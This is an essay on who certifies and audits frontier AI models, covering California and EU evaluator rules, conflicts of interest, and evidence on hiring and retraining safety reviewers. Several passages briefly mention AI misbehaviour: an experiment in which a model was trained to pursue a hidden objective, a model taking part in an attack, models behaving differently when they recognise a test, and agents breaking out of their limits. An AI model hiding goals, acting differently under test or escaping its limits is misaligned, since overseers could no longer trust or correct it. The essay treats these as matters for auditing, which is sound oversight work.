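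SB 813 allows verification organisations to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, if the payment doesn't depend on the result. It prohibits operational or management dependence on the company. The European Code defines an independent evaluator in very similar words, but also prohibits financial dependence. An organisation that earned 80% of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting the European definition, but might meet SB 813's requirements if it managed the conflict of interest well.

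Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers an incentive, because a court hearing a claim that an AI model caused harm can take an audit into account. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill partly because it found the safeguards for verifiers' competence inadequate. The objection is fair as long as nobody has defined "sufficient" expertise, though software companies have an interest in avoiding new audits.

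California Governor Newsom soon shortened the timetable with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18. The agency now has until May 1, 2027, instead of January 2028, to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and the register must open by December 1, 2027, instead of January 2029. The order also asks for advice on whether large developers should have to host verifiers on their premises.

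### The proposal to license auditors

The agency gave that advice in November after consulting four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces the main recommendation, that companies be required to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

CalMatters reported that the state would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed organisations would turn state standards into tests, keep assessing models, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

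Revoking a licence for lost expertise would go further than most rules for AI evaluators, which require checks only when people start. It would also be hard to apply, because an organisation with five biologists might lose the two who knew how to test models and still look well qualified on paper. To detect the loss, a regulator would need to see recent work or set the organisation a problem with a known answer.

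The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but it is unclear how hard he will push for licensing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices may matter elsewhere too.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no law requires outside evaluation. Illinois's audit law is at least a partial exception, but auditing whether a company kept its promises is different from testing whether its model is dangerous. An experienced compliance auditor could do the first well without knowing how to do the second.

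### Who is protected for speaking up?

California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (Governor of California, 2025). Its main protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally include reviewers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

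The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators. A researcher who tells an embedded evaluation team that a key test was faulty may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if the evaluators could quickly confirm the fault.

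The November report recommends extending the protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. This would help people who discover a problem during a three-month contract, or who dare to report one only after they leave. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors from retaliating against their staff for certain kinds of whistleblowing. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025.

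These rules reduce the risk to a reviewer, though they don't make anyone braver. They are more useful for a serious breach than for the everyday case in which Idris must decide whether to contradict Marta. He probably wouldn't think of himself as a whistleblower, and he would struggle to prove that a cool response from Marta was retaliation.

### Is AI auditing becoming a profession?

The most detailed formal rules on auditors' competence come from the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Their standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to a general certification standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

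A certification body has to define what knowledge it requires of both its auditors and the people who decide whether to grant the certificate, assess them and keep records. The people who make that decision can't have carried out the audit. If someone has advised a client on its management system, the body must wait two years before letting them audit that client, twice as long as the period in California's rule for former employees.

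The general standard also lists desirable personal qualities, including open-mindedness, tenacity and moral courage, which it describes as acting responsibly even when this is unpopular. No other rule for AI auditors comes as close to describing the capacity Idris needed, but the list is advisory. The standard suggests interviews, observation, feedback and examinations for assessing auditors in general, and leaves the choice to the certification body.

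These auditors certify how a company manages AI but don't test its models. For example, the auditing firm Schellman certified Anthropic's management system in January 2025.

Professional associations offer credentials for individuals. In 2025, ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own, and pass a multiple-choice examination on governing, running and auditing AI. The certificate can show that an experienced auditor has learned the basics of AI but, like the certificates in functional safety, it can't show what the auditor would do if a client wanted a finding removed.

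The British government has considered making AI assurance, its term for auditing and testing, a profession of its own. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), it promised to bring together professional and standards bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. A code of ethics would be particularly useful to evaluators who work alone inside a developer, because they could refuse an improper request by citing a rule their client already knew.

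Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions that includes questions about conflicts of interest. NPR reports that Conrad Stosz, chair of the evaluators' industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, still considers transparency in the field quite poor.

A profession normally certifies people in knowledge that its members agree on, but AI evaluators have little agreed knowledge so far. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. An exam written now might reward memorising methods that stop working next year. Evaluators agree more about conduct, such as disclosing who paid for a test and admitting what it didn't cover, so a code of ethics could reasonably come before a technical licence.

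The range of subjects evaluators must cover is another obstacle. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, which list expertise from cybersecurity to mental health. The group also wants auditors to examine both a company's technology and its incentives. No one could qualify in every subject, so it makes more sense to license each person for a particular kind of evaluation and to judge the range of skills across a team.

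### Evaluators inside the companies

After the incidents of summer 2026, several developers promised to let outside evaluators look more closely. On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR, it includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on safety practices.

Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access similar to an employee's. It has since added a team from METR. In November, OpenAI agreed to host a team from Apollo.

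Embedding can improve an evaluator's judgement by giving her information that a test report leaves out. She might overhear that a team has stopped trusting a measure, or notice that nobody writes down the objections one engineer raises at every meeting. But after months of working alongside her hosts, she may find it harder to tell them that their safety case is bad. An embedded evaluator therefore needs more independence of mind than someone who tests a model remotely.

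The choice of Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest, because Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed this. An Accenture evaluator who reports that Claude is unsafe could hurt another part of Accenture that earns money from it. AB 1405's test is whether an interest would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, and under it Accenture would at least have to explain how it keeps its evaluation work separate from that business. But the law isn't in force yet, and an embedded evaluation might not count as a covered audit.

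### Who pays, who chooses and who gets access?

Most evaluators who accept no fee still depend on developers for something. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free computing power and access to unreleased models, but that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family that took part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

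This doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI. But a staff member, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships so that the laboratories would keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her much the same.

Developers also control the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release and narrowed its work to fit, but got only four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A very good evaluator with four days may find less than an average one with 20, so an assessment of evaluators' competence has to account for the conditions they work under.

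An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the kind of access matters too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. A regulator could still use the same kind of exercise to check whether an evaluator can find a fault that someone else already knows about.

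In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories also want evaluators to keep full editorial control. Developers are legitimately concerned about secrets, since a model's design could leak through each additional group. Good information security is therefore part of an evaluator's competence, as the European Code recognises.

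The way auditors are paid may be easier to fix. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl compares paid AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if they disliked the rating. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete on speed and cost in the same way, because a strict one would lose customers. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The California report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies.

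Good experimental evidence for combining these ideas comes from another industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

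Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants in that group polluted less. The auditors' technical skill was presumably about the same in both groups, so better incentives alone made their reports much more honest. But the study tested the changes together, so it can't show whether a common pool or random assignment would have been enough without the repeated measurements. Measurements of chimney emissions are also easier to repeat than measurements of an AI model, because evaluators still disagree about what to measure in a model.

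Scholl objects that assigning auditors at random removes their incentive to develop better tests, since they would get the same work anyway. I find this less worrying than letting developers choose their auditors. Competition improves tests only if customers want better ones, and according to Scholl, developers prefer quick, cheap ones. Under random assignment, a regulator could still reward auditors whose methods find faults that others miss.

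A bigger difficulty is that random assignment needs several competent evaluators to choose from. The field is small, and people move between organizations. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Stosz, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer might leave an evaluation to someone who has never done one. It would often be better to accept a disclosed connection and have a second team with no such connection check a sample of the work.

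O'Shaughnessy warns that legal requirements also have a drawback, because companies that commission an assessment only to comply tend to do the minimum. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to change anything important.

### What each role requires and what anyone tests

The table compares the requirements as of November 2026, including rules not yet in force. A dash means the rule or advertisement sets no specific requirement.

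| Role | Technical knowledge | Independence | Judgement | Ethics | What is tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker at a developer | — | — | A "reasoned and balanced" approach to risk, if the company signed the European Code | No retaliation against staff who report risks | No set test |
| Head of Preparedness at OpenAI | Deep expertise and experience of evaluations | — | Comfort with high-stakes judgements | — | Whatever OpenAI chooses to test |
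| Overseer of a high-risk system in the EU | Necessary competence and training | Authority to overrule the system | Awareness of automation bias | — | Whatever the employer chooses to test |
| Outside evaluator under the European Code | Expertise in the risk and in testing models | No financial, operational or management dependence | — | Protection of confidential information | Qualifications, which the developer checks |
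| Registered auditor in California | A list of any certifications | No interest likely to impair objectivity | — | Integrity; no retaliation against own staff | Nothing beforehand; the state can investigate complaints |
| Verification organisation in California | Staff with sufficient expertise | No operational or management dependence; no fee that depends on the result | — | Integrity, on pain of suspension | An application, under criteria due in May 2027 |
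| Certification auditor under ISO/IEC 42006 | Knowledge of AI and management systems | No recent advisory work for the client | Open-mindedness, as advice only | Moral courage, as advice only | Competence, by methods the certification body chooses |

The requirements are strictest for outsiders who check a company's work and loosest for the person who accepts the risk. Lawmakers have practical reasons for this, since they can define a conflict of interest far more easily than good judgement, and shareholders would resist a state examination for chief executives. But British regulators approve bank chief executives without such an examination. The rules in the table would not have required anyone to check beforehand whether Marta was fit to approve a release.

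## How should AI safety staff be selected, trained and re-assessed?

An AI company that chooses release reviewers by years of experience and an informal interview is using two of the weakest hiring methods psychologists have studied.

### How well do hiring methods predict performance?

Studies of hiring methods usually measure later job performance by supervisors' ratings. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of such studies dominated the field for decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that many of the 1998 figures were too high.

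They traced the problem to a statistical correction. Suppose a company tests applicants and hires the top half. It only sees how those people perform, so the correlation between test scores and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers can correct for this by raising the correlation, in this example by 67%. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing staff whom the employer had hired by some other method. Their scores usually vary nearly as much as those of applicants, so the right correction is generally less than 10%. Earlier researchers had often applied the large correction to every study.

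*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new validity estimates side by side. The table gives those most relevant to safety staff. Validity should be above the low estimate in about nine workplaces in ten. The last column gives the chance that someone who scores above average will also perform above average, assuming a normal distribution.

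| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Low estimate | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and rating scale for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample (candidates do part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 60% |
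| Assessment centre (several exercises, such as role-plays, in front of assessors) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 59% |
| Situational judgement test (candidates judge possible responses to a problem) | — | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.13 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

The differences in the last column matter more when an employer has many applicants to choose from. If ten people apply and the employer hires the one who scores highest on a structured interview of average validity, it can expect the new hire to perform better than about 74% of the applicants. If it instead hires the applicant with the most years of experience, the expected figure is about 54%.

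The best methods sample the job itself, so a company should get more from a test it builds around its own reviews than from a general one it buys. Sackett and colleagues later raised the validity estimate for assessment centres to 0.33, the same as for work samples. Quality varies a lot, though. The validity of structured interviews is between 0.18 and 0.66 in most workplaces, and Sackett and colleagues suspect that some employers take shortcuts in designing their assessments. An older analysis found that assessment centres predicted better when psychologists and managers both did the rating than when either group did it alone.

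The estimated validity of cognitive tests has fallen furthest since 1998. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and puts it at 0.22. Some critics say the larger corrections were right because existing staff are a much narrower group than applicants. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that this narrowing would generally have a large effect only if the new test correlated at about 0.7 or more with whatever the employer originally used to hire, and different hiring methods rarely correlate above 0.5.

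Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, calls their conclusions premature and objects that they did not account for job complexity. This matters for safety staff because cognitive tests have usually predicted performance better in complex jobs. The dispute continued in 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues defended the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

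A cognitive test will do little to separate the candidates on an AI company's shortlist, because nearly everyone on it will have done well in a demanding degree and their scores will bunch together. In American studies, Black candidates also score an average of 0.79 standard deviations lower than White candidates on cognitive tests, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews, so relying on the tests would exclude many more Black candidates. When Sackett and colleagues combined six selection methods, they calculated a validity of 0.61, which fell only to 0.56 without the cognitive test. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* reaches a similar conclusion.

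### Do integrity tests work?

Integrity tests ask about matters such as past theft or attitudes to rule-breaking. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) combined 665 correlations and estimated the tests' validity for job performance at 0.41. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), by Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, included only the 104 studies that met professional standards and estimated it at 0.15. The estimate was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. Other psychologists criticised this analysis, but Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues stood by it in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*.

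The tests seem better at predicting misconduct, with a validity of 0.32, but this figure depends heavily on how researchers measured misconduct. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when researchers used the employer's records. People candid enough to admit past theft on a questionnaire may also admit later theft, which would inflate the higher figure. Records omit undetected misconduct, so the lower figure may be too low.

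A company can't learn much from either figure about the kind of dishonesty it should worry about in a reviewer, such as writing "acceptable with monitoring" about a release she thinks is unsafe. A test that rewards strict respect for rules could even lower the score of someone who would take a concern to her manager's boss. A company could reasonably skip integrity tests and spend the time checking references.

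### Would these figures hold for safety decisions?

All of these estimates mostly measure how well a hiring method predicts supervisors' opinions, which is a weakness when selecting safety staff. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are limited to supervisors' ratings of overall performance. A reviewer who has delayed three launches may get a poor rating from a manager who wanted to launch. If so, a hiring method that predicts ratings well could select people who don't delay launches.

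The test that looks best can depend on how performance is measured. Two critics noted that cognitive ability predicts people's handgun marksmanship better than it predicts the ratings their supervisors give them.

Direct observation is also an imperfect measure of how people work day to day. In the 1980s, US Army researchers had soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. This measured the best the soldiers could do, whereas their everyday work also depended on how hard they tried. Similarly, a release reviewer will probably read a safety case very closely during an assessment, but the company needs to know how closely she reads the ninth one in a busy month.

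Finally, a correlation describes the whole range of performance, most of which lies between mediocre and very good work, while safety depends more on a few very bad decisions. A method could distinguish excellent reviewers from average ones without identifying the rare person who would approve something disastrous. Sackett and colleagues advise treating their figures as a guide to which methods are more likely to be useful, not as estimates for any particular workplace, and an AI company can conclude little more than that from them.

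### Screening for a rare failure

Suppose 200 people apply for safety posts, and 10 of them would fail badly in the job. A test catches 70% of such people and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 7 of the 10 and 38 of the other 190, or 45 people in all. Of the 155 who pass the test, 3 would fail badly in the job, so the failure rate falls from 5% to about 1.9%.

This is a large improvement for the company, but it means much less for a person the test flags, because only 7 of the 45 people flagged (16%) would have failed.

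The invented test is also better than any single method in the table. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, catching 70% at this rate of false alarms requires a validity of about 0.58. A test with a validity of 0.42 that also flagged 45 people would catch only five or six of the ten, and the failure rate among those who pass would be about 2.9%.

The company could give the 45 a second, different test and reject only those who fail both. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 5 of the 7 and 8 of the 38 would fail again. The company would turn away 13 people instead of 45, but the failure rate among the rest would be about 2.7%. That may be a good trade if qualified people are scarce, and a bad one if 155 acceptable candidates are competing for six jobs.

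Nobody knows whether a test catches 70% of the people who would go on to fail badly. To find out, researchers would need people who had failed badly and had taken the test beforehand. Even if they found ten and the test had caught seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Bad safety decisions often never come to light, so a company has to keep assessing people after hiring them.

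### A scheme for one release reviewer

Suppose Marta's company wants a second reviewer to work beside Idris, and Noor applies. The table sets out what the company could do and how much of it is based on evidence.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Role profile | Lists the reviews the job covers and the mistakes that would matter most | Indirect evidence, since methods built around a job predict best |
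| Structured interview | Has two assessors separately rate answers about past behaviour | Evidence from ordinary jobs |
| Work sample | Gives Noor a safety case with planted flaws | Evidence from ordinary jobs and journal reviewing |
| Supervised period | Has Noor and Idris review the same cases for three months | Inference from practice in other industries |
| Limited authority | Lets her close safety questions alone on minor updates | Inference |
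| Full authority | Extends this to new models after about a year | Inference |
| Simulated decisions | Runs short exercises every month and a long one twice a year | Evidence from medicine; inference for AI |
| Forecast log | Scores her forecasts on questions that resolve within weeks | Evidence for short-term questions only |
| Reassessment | Tests her again every year, and after any big change in the models | Evidence that unused skills fade; the interval is inference |
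| Withdrawal of authority | Has a panel from outside the release team decide | Inference |

In the interview, an assessor might say, "Tell me about a time you thought a colleague's result was wrong." A candidate who only mentioned the problem to a friend would score 1 out of 5. A candidate who checked the result, told the colleague, and followed up with someone who could act would score 5. Candidates would also have to name someone who was there, and the company would call that person.

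For the work sample, Noor gets four hours with the safety case for an older model, which contains six flaws. For example, a key test was run on an earlier version of the model, and one tester's doubts appear in an appendix but not in the summary.

The company should plant several flaws because even good reviewers miss most of them. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent papers with nine major errors to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. Before training, the reviewers found 2.6 errors on average, and training barely helped. Suppose a good safety reviewer finds 60% of planted flaws and a weak one finds 30%. With one planted flaw, 60% of good reviewers and 30% of weak ones would pass. With six flaws and a pass mark of three, 82% of good reviewers and 26% of weak ones would pass.

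A candidate who objects to everything will find every flaw, so the assessors also count false alarms. Noor finds four of the six flaws, raises one mistaken objection, and gets the job.

Noor will advise on releases but never decide them, so her "authority" is the right to close a safety question with her own signature. She should be able to ask for a pause from her first day, because a mistaken pause usually delays work by hours, while a mistaken approval may be irreversible. She gains the right to close questions later, in stages. During the supervised period, she and Idris write down their verdicts before discussing them. Otherwise she might mainly learn to agree with Idris, and the company would mistake this for progress.

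Withdrawing authority needs as much care as granting it. If Noor starts missing a kind of flaw she used to find, she goes back to supervised work until she has caught up. If she has hidden a mistake, the company immediately suspends her right to close questions, though she can still raise concerns. A panel then hears her side and gives written reasons for its decision. The panel includes an outside assessor and excludes any manager whose launch she has delayed. One failed test should never be enough to remove her, because even a fairly accurate test flags many good people.

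### How fast do skills fade?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had just after training, and performance fell more on thinking tasks than on physical ones. A drop of that size would put an average person below about 92% of those who had just finished the course.

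A 2012 review of advanced life support training by Yang and colleagues found that knowledge and skills both declined within six months to a year, and that skills declined faster. People often keep the knowledge after they have lost the skill, so someone could pass a written test at the end of the year but no longer be able to do the job.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues similarly found that 16 airline pilots could still fly a simulator by hand reasonably well after years of relying on automation. But many had trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, or recognising that an instrument had failed. The equivalent for a reviewer who uses AI tools all day would be still reading safety cases fluently but becoming less able to notice when one doesn't make sense.

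Frequent short practice seems to work better than an annual course. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a dummy every month, or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who had practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 15% of those who had practised once a year. The monthly group was small, and chest compressions are a much simpler skill than reviewing a safety case. Still, if a company can spare a safety reviewer for twelve hours of training a year, it would probably do better to spread those hours across the year.

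Serious flaws may also be rare in the safety cases that reviewers read, which could make them easier to miss. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports partly address this with software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test.

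A company could do the same by planting a flaw in, say, one case in ten. This would keep Noor in the habit of finding flaws and show how she works when she doesn't know she is being tested. Someone would have to reveal each planted flaw before the case reached Marta, so that no real decision depended on it.

### What can exercises add?

The best evidence for simulation training comes from medicine. Cook and colleagues, in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (2011), combined 609 studies, most of which compared simulator training with no training. Simulator training improved knowledge and skills by more than one standard deviation, and patient outcomes by about half a standard deviation. Almost any sensible training should beat none, so these figures don't show that simulators are better than a good discussion of past cases.

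Much of the benefit of an exercise may come from the discussion afterwards. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, found across 46 samples that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. An AI company with only two hours for an exercise should therefore stop the action early enough to leave time for a debrief.

Governments, research institutes and AI companies already rehearse AI incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds exercises in which teams work through possible scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet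 members in a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. On a much larger scale, RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games that the research organisation ran between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios.

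Tabletop exercises are good for finding gaps in plans. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, used one to try out a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The exercises are weaker evidence about people, because findings like RAND's come from players' feedback, which can show what the players thought was missing but not whether they would now make better decisions. Good judgement is also easy to overlook in a group of 20, where one person may do most of the talking.

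To assess Noor, the company would need a smaller exercise with ambiguous information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a suitable starting point, an exercise in which players receive unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. Assessors could give Noor the first three messages and ask what she wants to know, what she would stop, and what evidence would make her restart it. In some versions, the alarm should turn out to be false.

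New US guidance could supply material for testing staff. In October 2026, three government agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The agencies recommend drills, and say that work should start or resume only when leaders are satisfied with the risk. They also suggest replaying the record of an incident to check that new safeguards would have caught it. A company could use the same record to test Noor, pausing it where someone decided to carry on and asking what she would do. She would need to be new to the incident, because hindsight makes the right answer obvious.

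### Adapting the scheme

A board is unlikely to reject a chief executive for missing two flaws in a safety case, but it could decide separately whether that executive should have the authority to approve releases. OpenAI's framework already lets its chief executive designate someone else to decide on releases, and a board could require this of an executive who did badly at finding flaws.

The executive also needs a different work sample, one that tests whether they notice when reviewers are unhappy, since finding technical flaws is the reviewers' job. The board could prepare a file in which the summary is more confident than the head reviewer's notes, and see whether the executive asks to speak to her. A simulation could include a competitor announcing a new model halfway through. Before a major release, the executive would defend part of a Personal Understanding Statement without help. Once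 a year, a board committee would read the recorded reasons and objections for each release, because the executive makes too few decisions for a useful forecast score. Assessment centres have a fair record with managers in general, but the rest of this proposal is inference. The proposal also depends on directors being willing to overrule the person they work with most closely.

An independent evaluator's employer would run the scheme, or a regulator could. A developer may complain about her but should have no say in withdrawing her authority. At first she could sign reports only with a colleague, and then lead one kind of evaluation at a time.

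For her work sample, she would test a model that somebody has trained to have a hidden fault, as in Anthropic's experiment with four teams. In one version she would get too little access to find the fault, and would pass if she stated clearly in her report what she could not check. The interview should cover her shares, past clients and any plans to work for a developer. For reassessment, a second team could repeat a random sample of her tests. This is the best-supported part of the scheme, because repeat measurements were among the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Her employer could also compare her draft reports with the final versions to see whether her criticisms tend to disappear after the developer comments.

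### What could go wrong?

People will prepare for any test that affects their career. Sackett and colleagues point out that practice improves scores on work samples and knowledge tests more readily than scores on intelligence or personality tests. This is mostly an advantage here, because someone who spends a month learning to find flaws in safety cases has learned part of the job. But if the flaws used in the test leak, candidates can memorise them instead, so the company has to write new ones each time. Assessors should also watch candidates do at least part of the work without AI tools.

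A shortage of candidates is harder to overcome. With ten applicants, a structured interview of average validity yields someone better than about 74% of applicants. With two, the figure is 59%. A company with few applicants should therefore put more of its effort into training and the supervised period. It can also recruit from outside AI, for example accident investigators or people who have audited hospitals. A test of AI knowledge would exclude most of them before they could learn it, so the work sample could use a safety case from their own industry.

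Using one standard for everybody may produce reviewers who all think alike. The company can check for this by comparing which planted flaws each person finds. Suppose Idris finds 14 of 20 flaws. One candidate finds 13, all of which Idris also found. Another finds only 9, but 5 of them are among the 6 he missed. Idris and the first candidate together find 14, while Idris and the second find 19. If the company ranks candidates by their individual scores, it will wrongly hire the first. It should also choose assessors with different backgrounds, since assessors decide what counts as a flaw.

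An employer that wants quiet reviewers could follow every step of this scheme and still get them. For example, it could put "works constructively with product teams" in the role profile and mark people down on that criterion whenever they object. Having an outside assessor score the work samples makes this harder, because the scores will show if the company keeps rejecting or removing the people who find the most flaws. But someone with power over the company, such as an independent director or a regulator, has to see those scores. Otherwise the scheme gives little protection against an employer acting in bad faith, and could make the employer's choices look more respectable than they are.

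The criteria will also go out of date. A company can reduce the problem by separating lasting requirements from temporary ones. For example, reviewers will always need to find out which version of a model a test covered, but knowing how current models behave when they recognise a test may be worthless in a year. That item in the role profile should have an expiry date. Outdated evidence can stay in use for a long time. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published 0.51 as the validity of cognitive tests, using data that were already decades old, and employers were still citing the figure more than twenty years later.

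A single AI company is unlikely to find out whether its own scheme works. Detecting a validity of 0.42 with reasonable confidence takes about 42 people, and by the time a company with a dozen reviewers had hired that many, the job would have changed. Several companies could find out sooner if they gave candidates the same work sample and pooled the results, but they would first have to agree on how to tell a good reviewer from a bad one.
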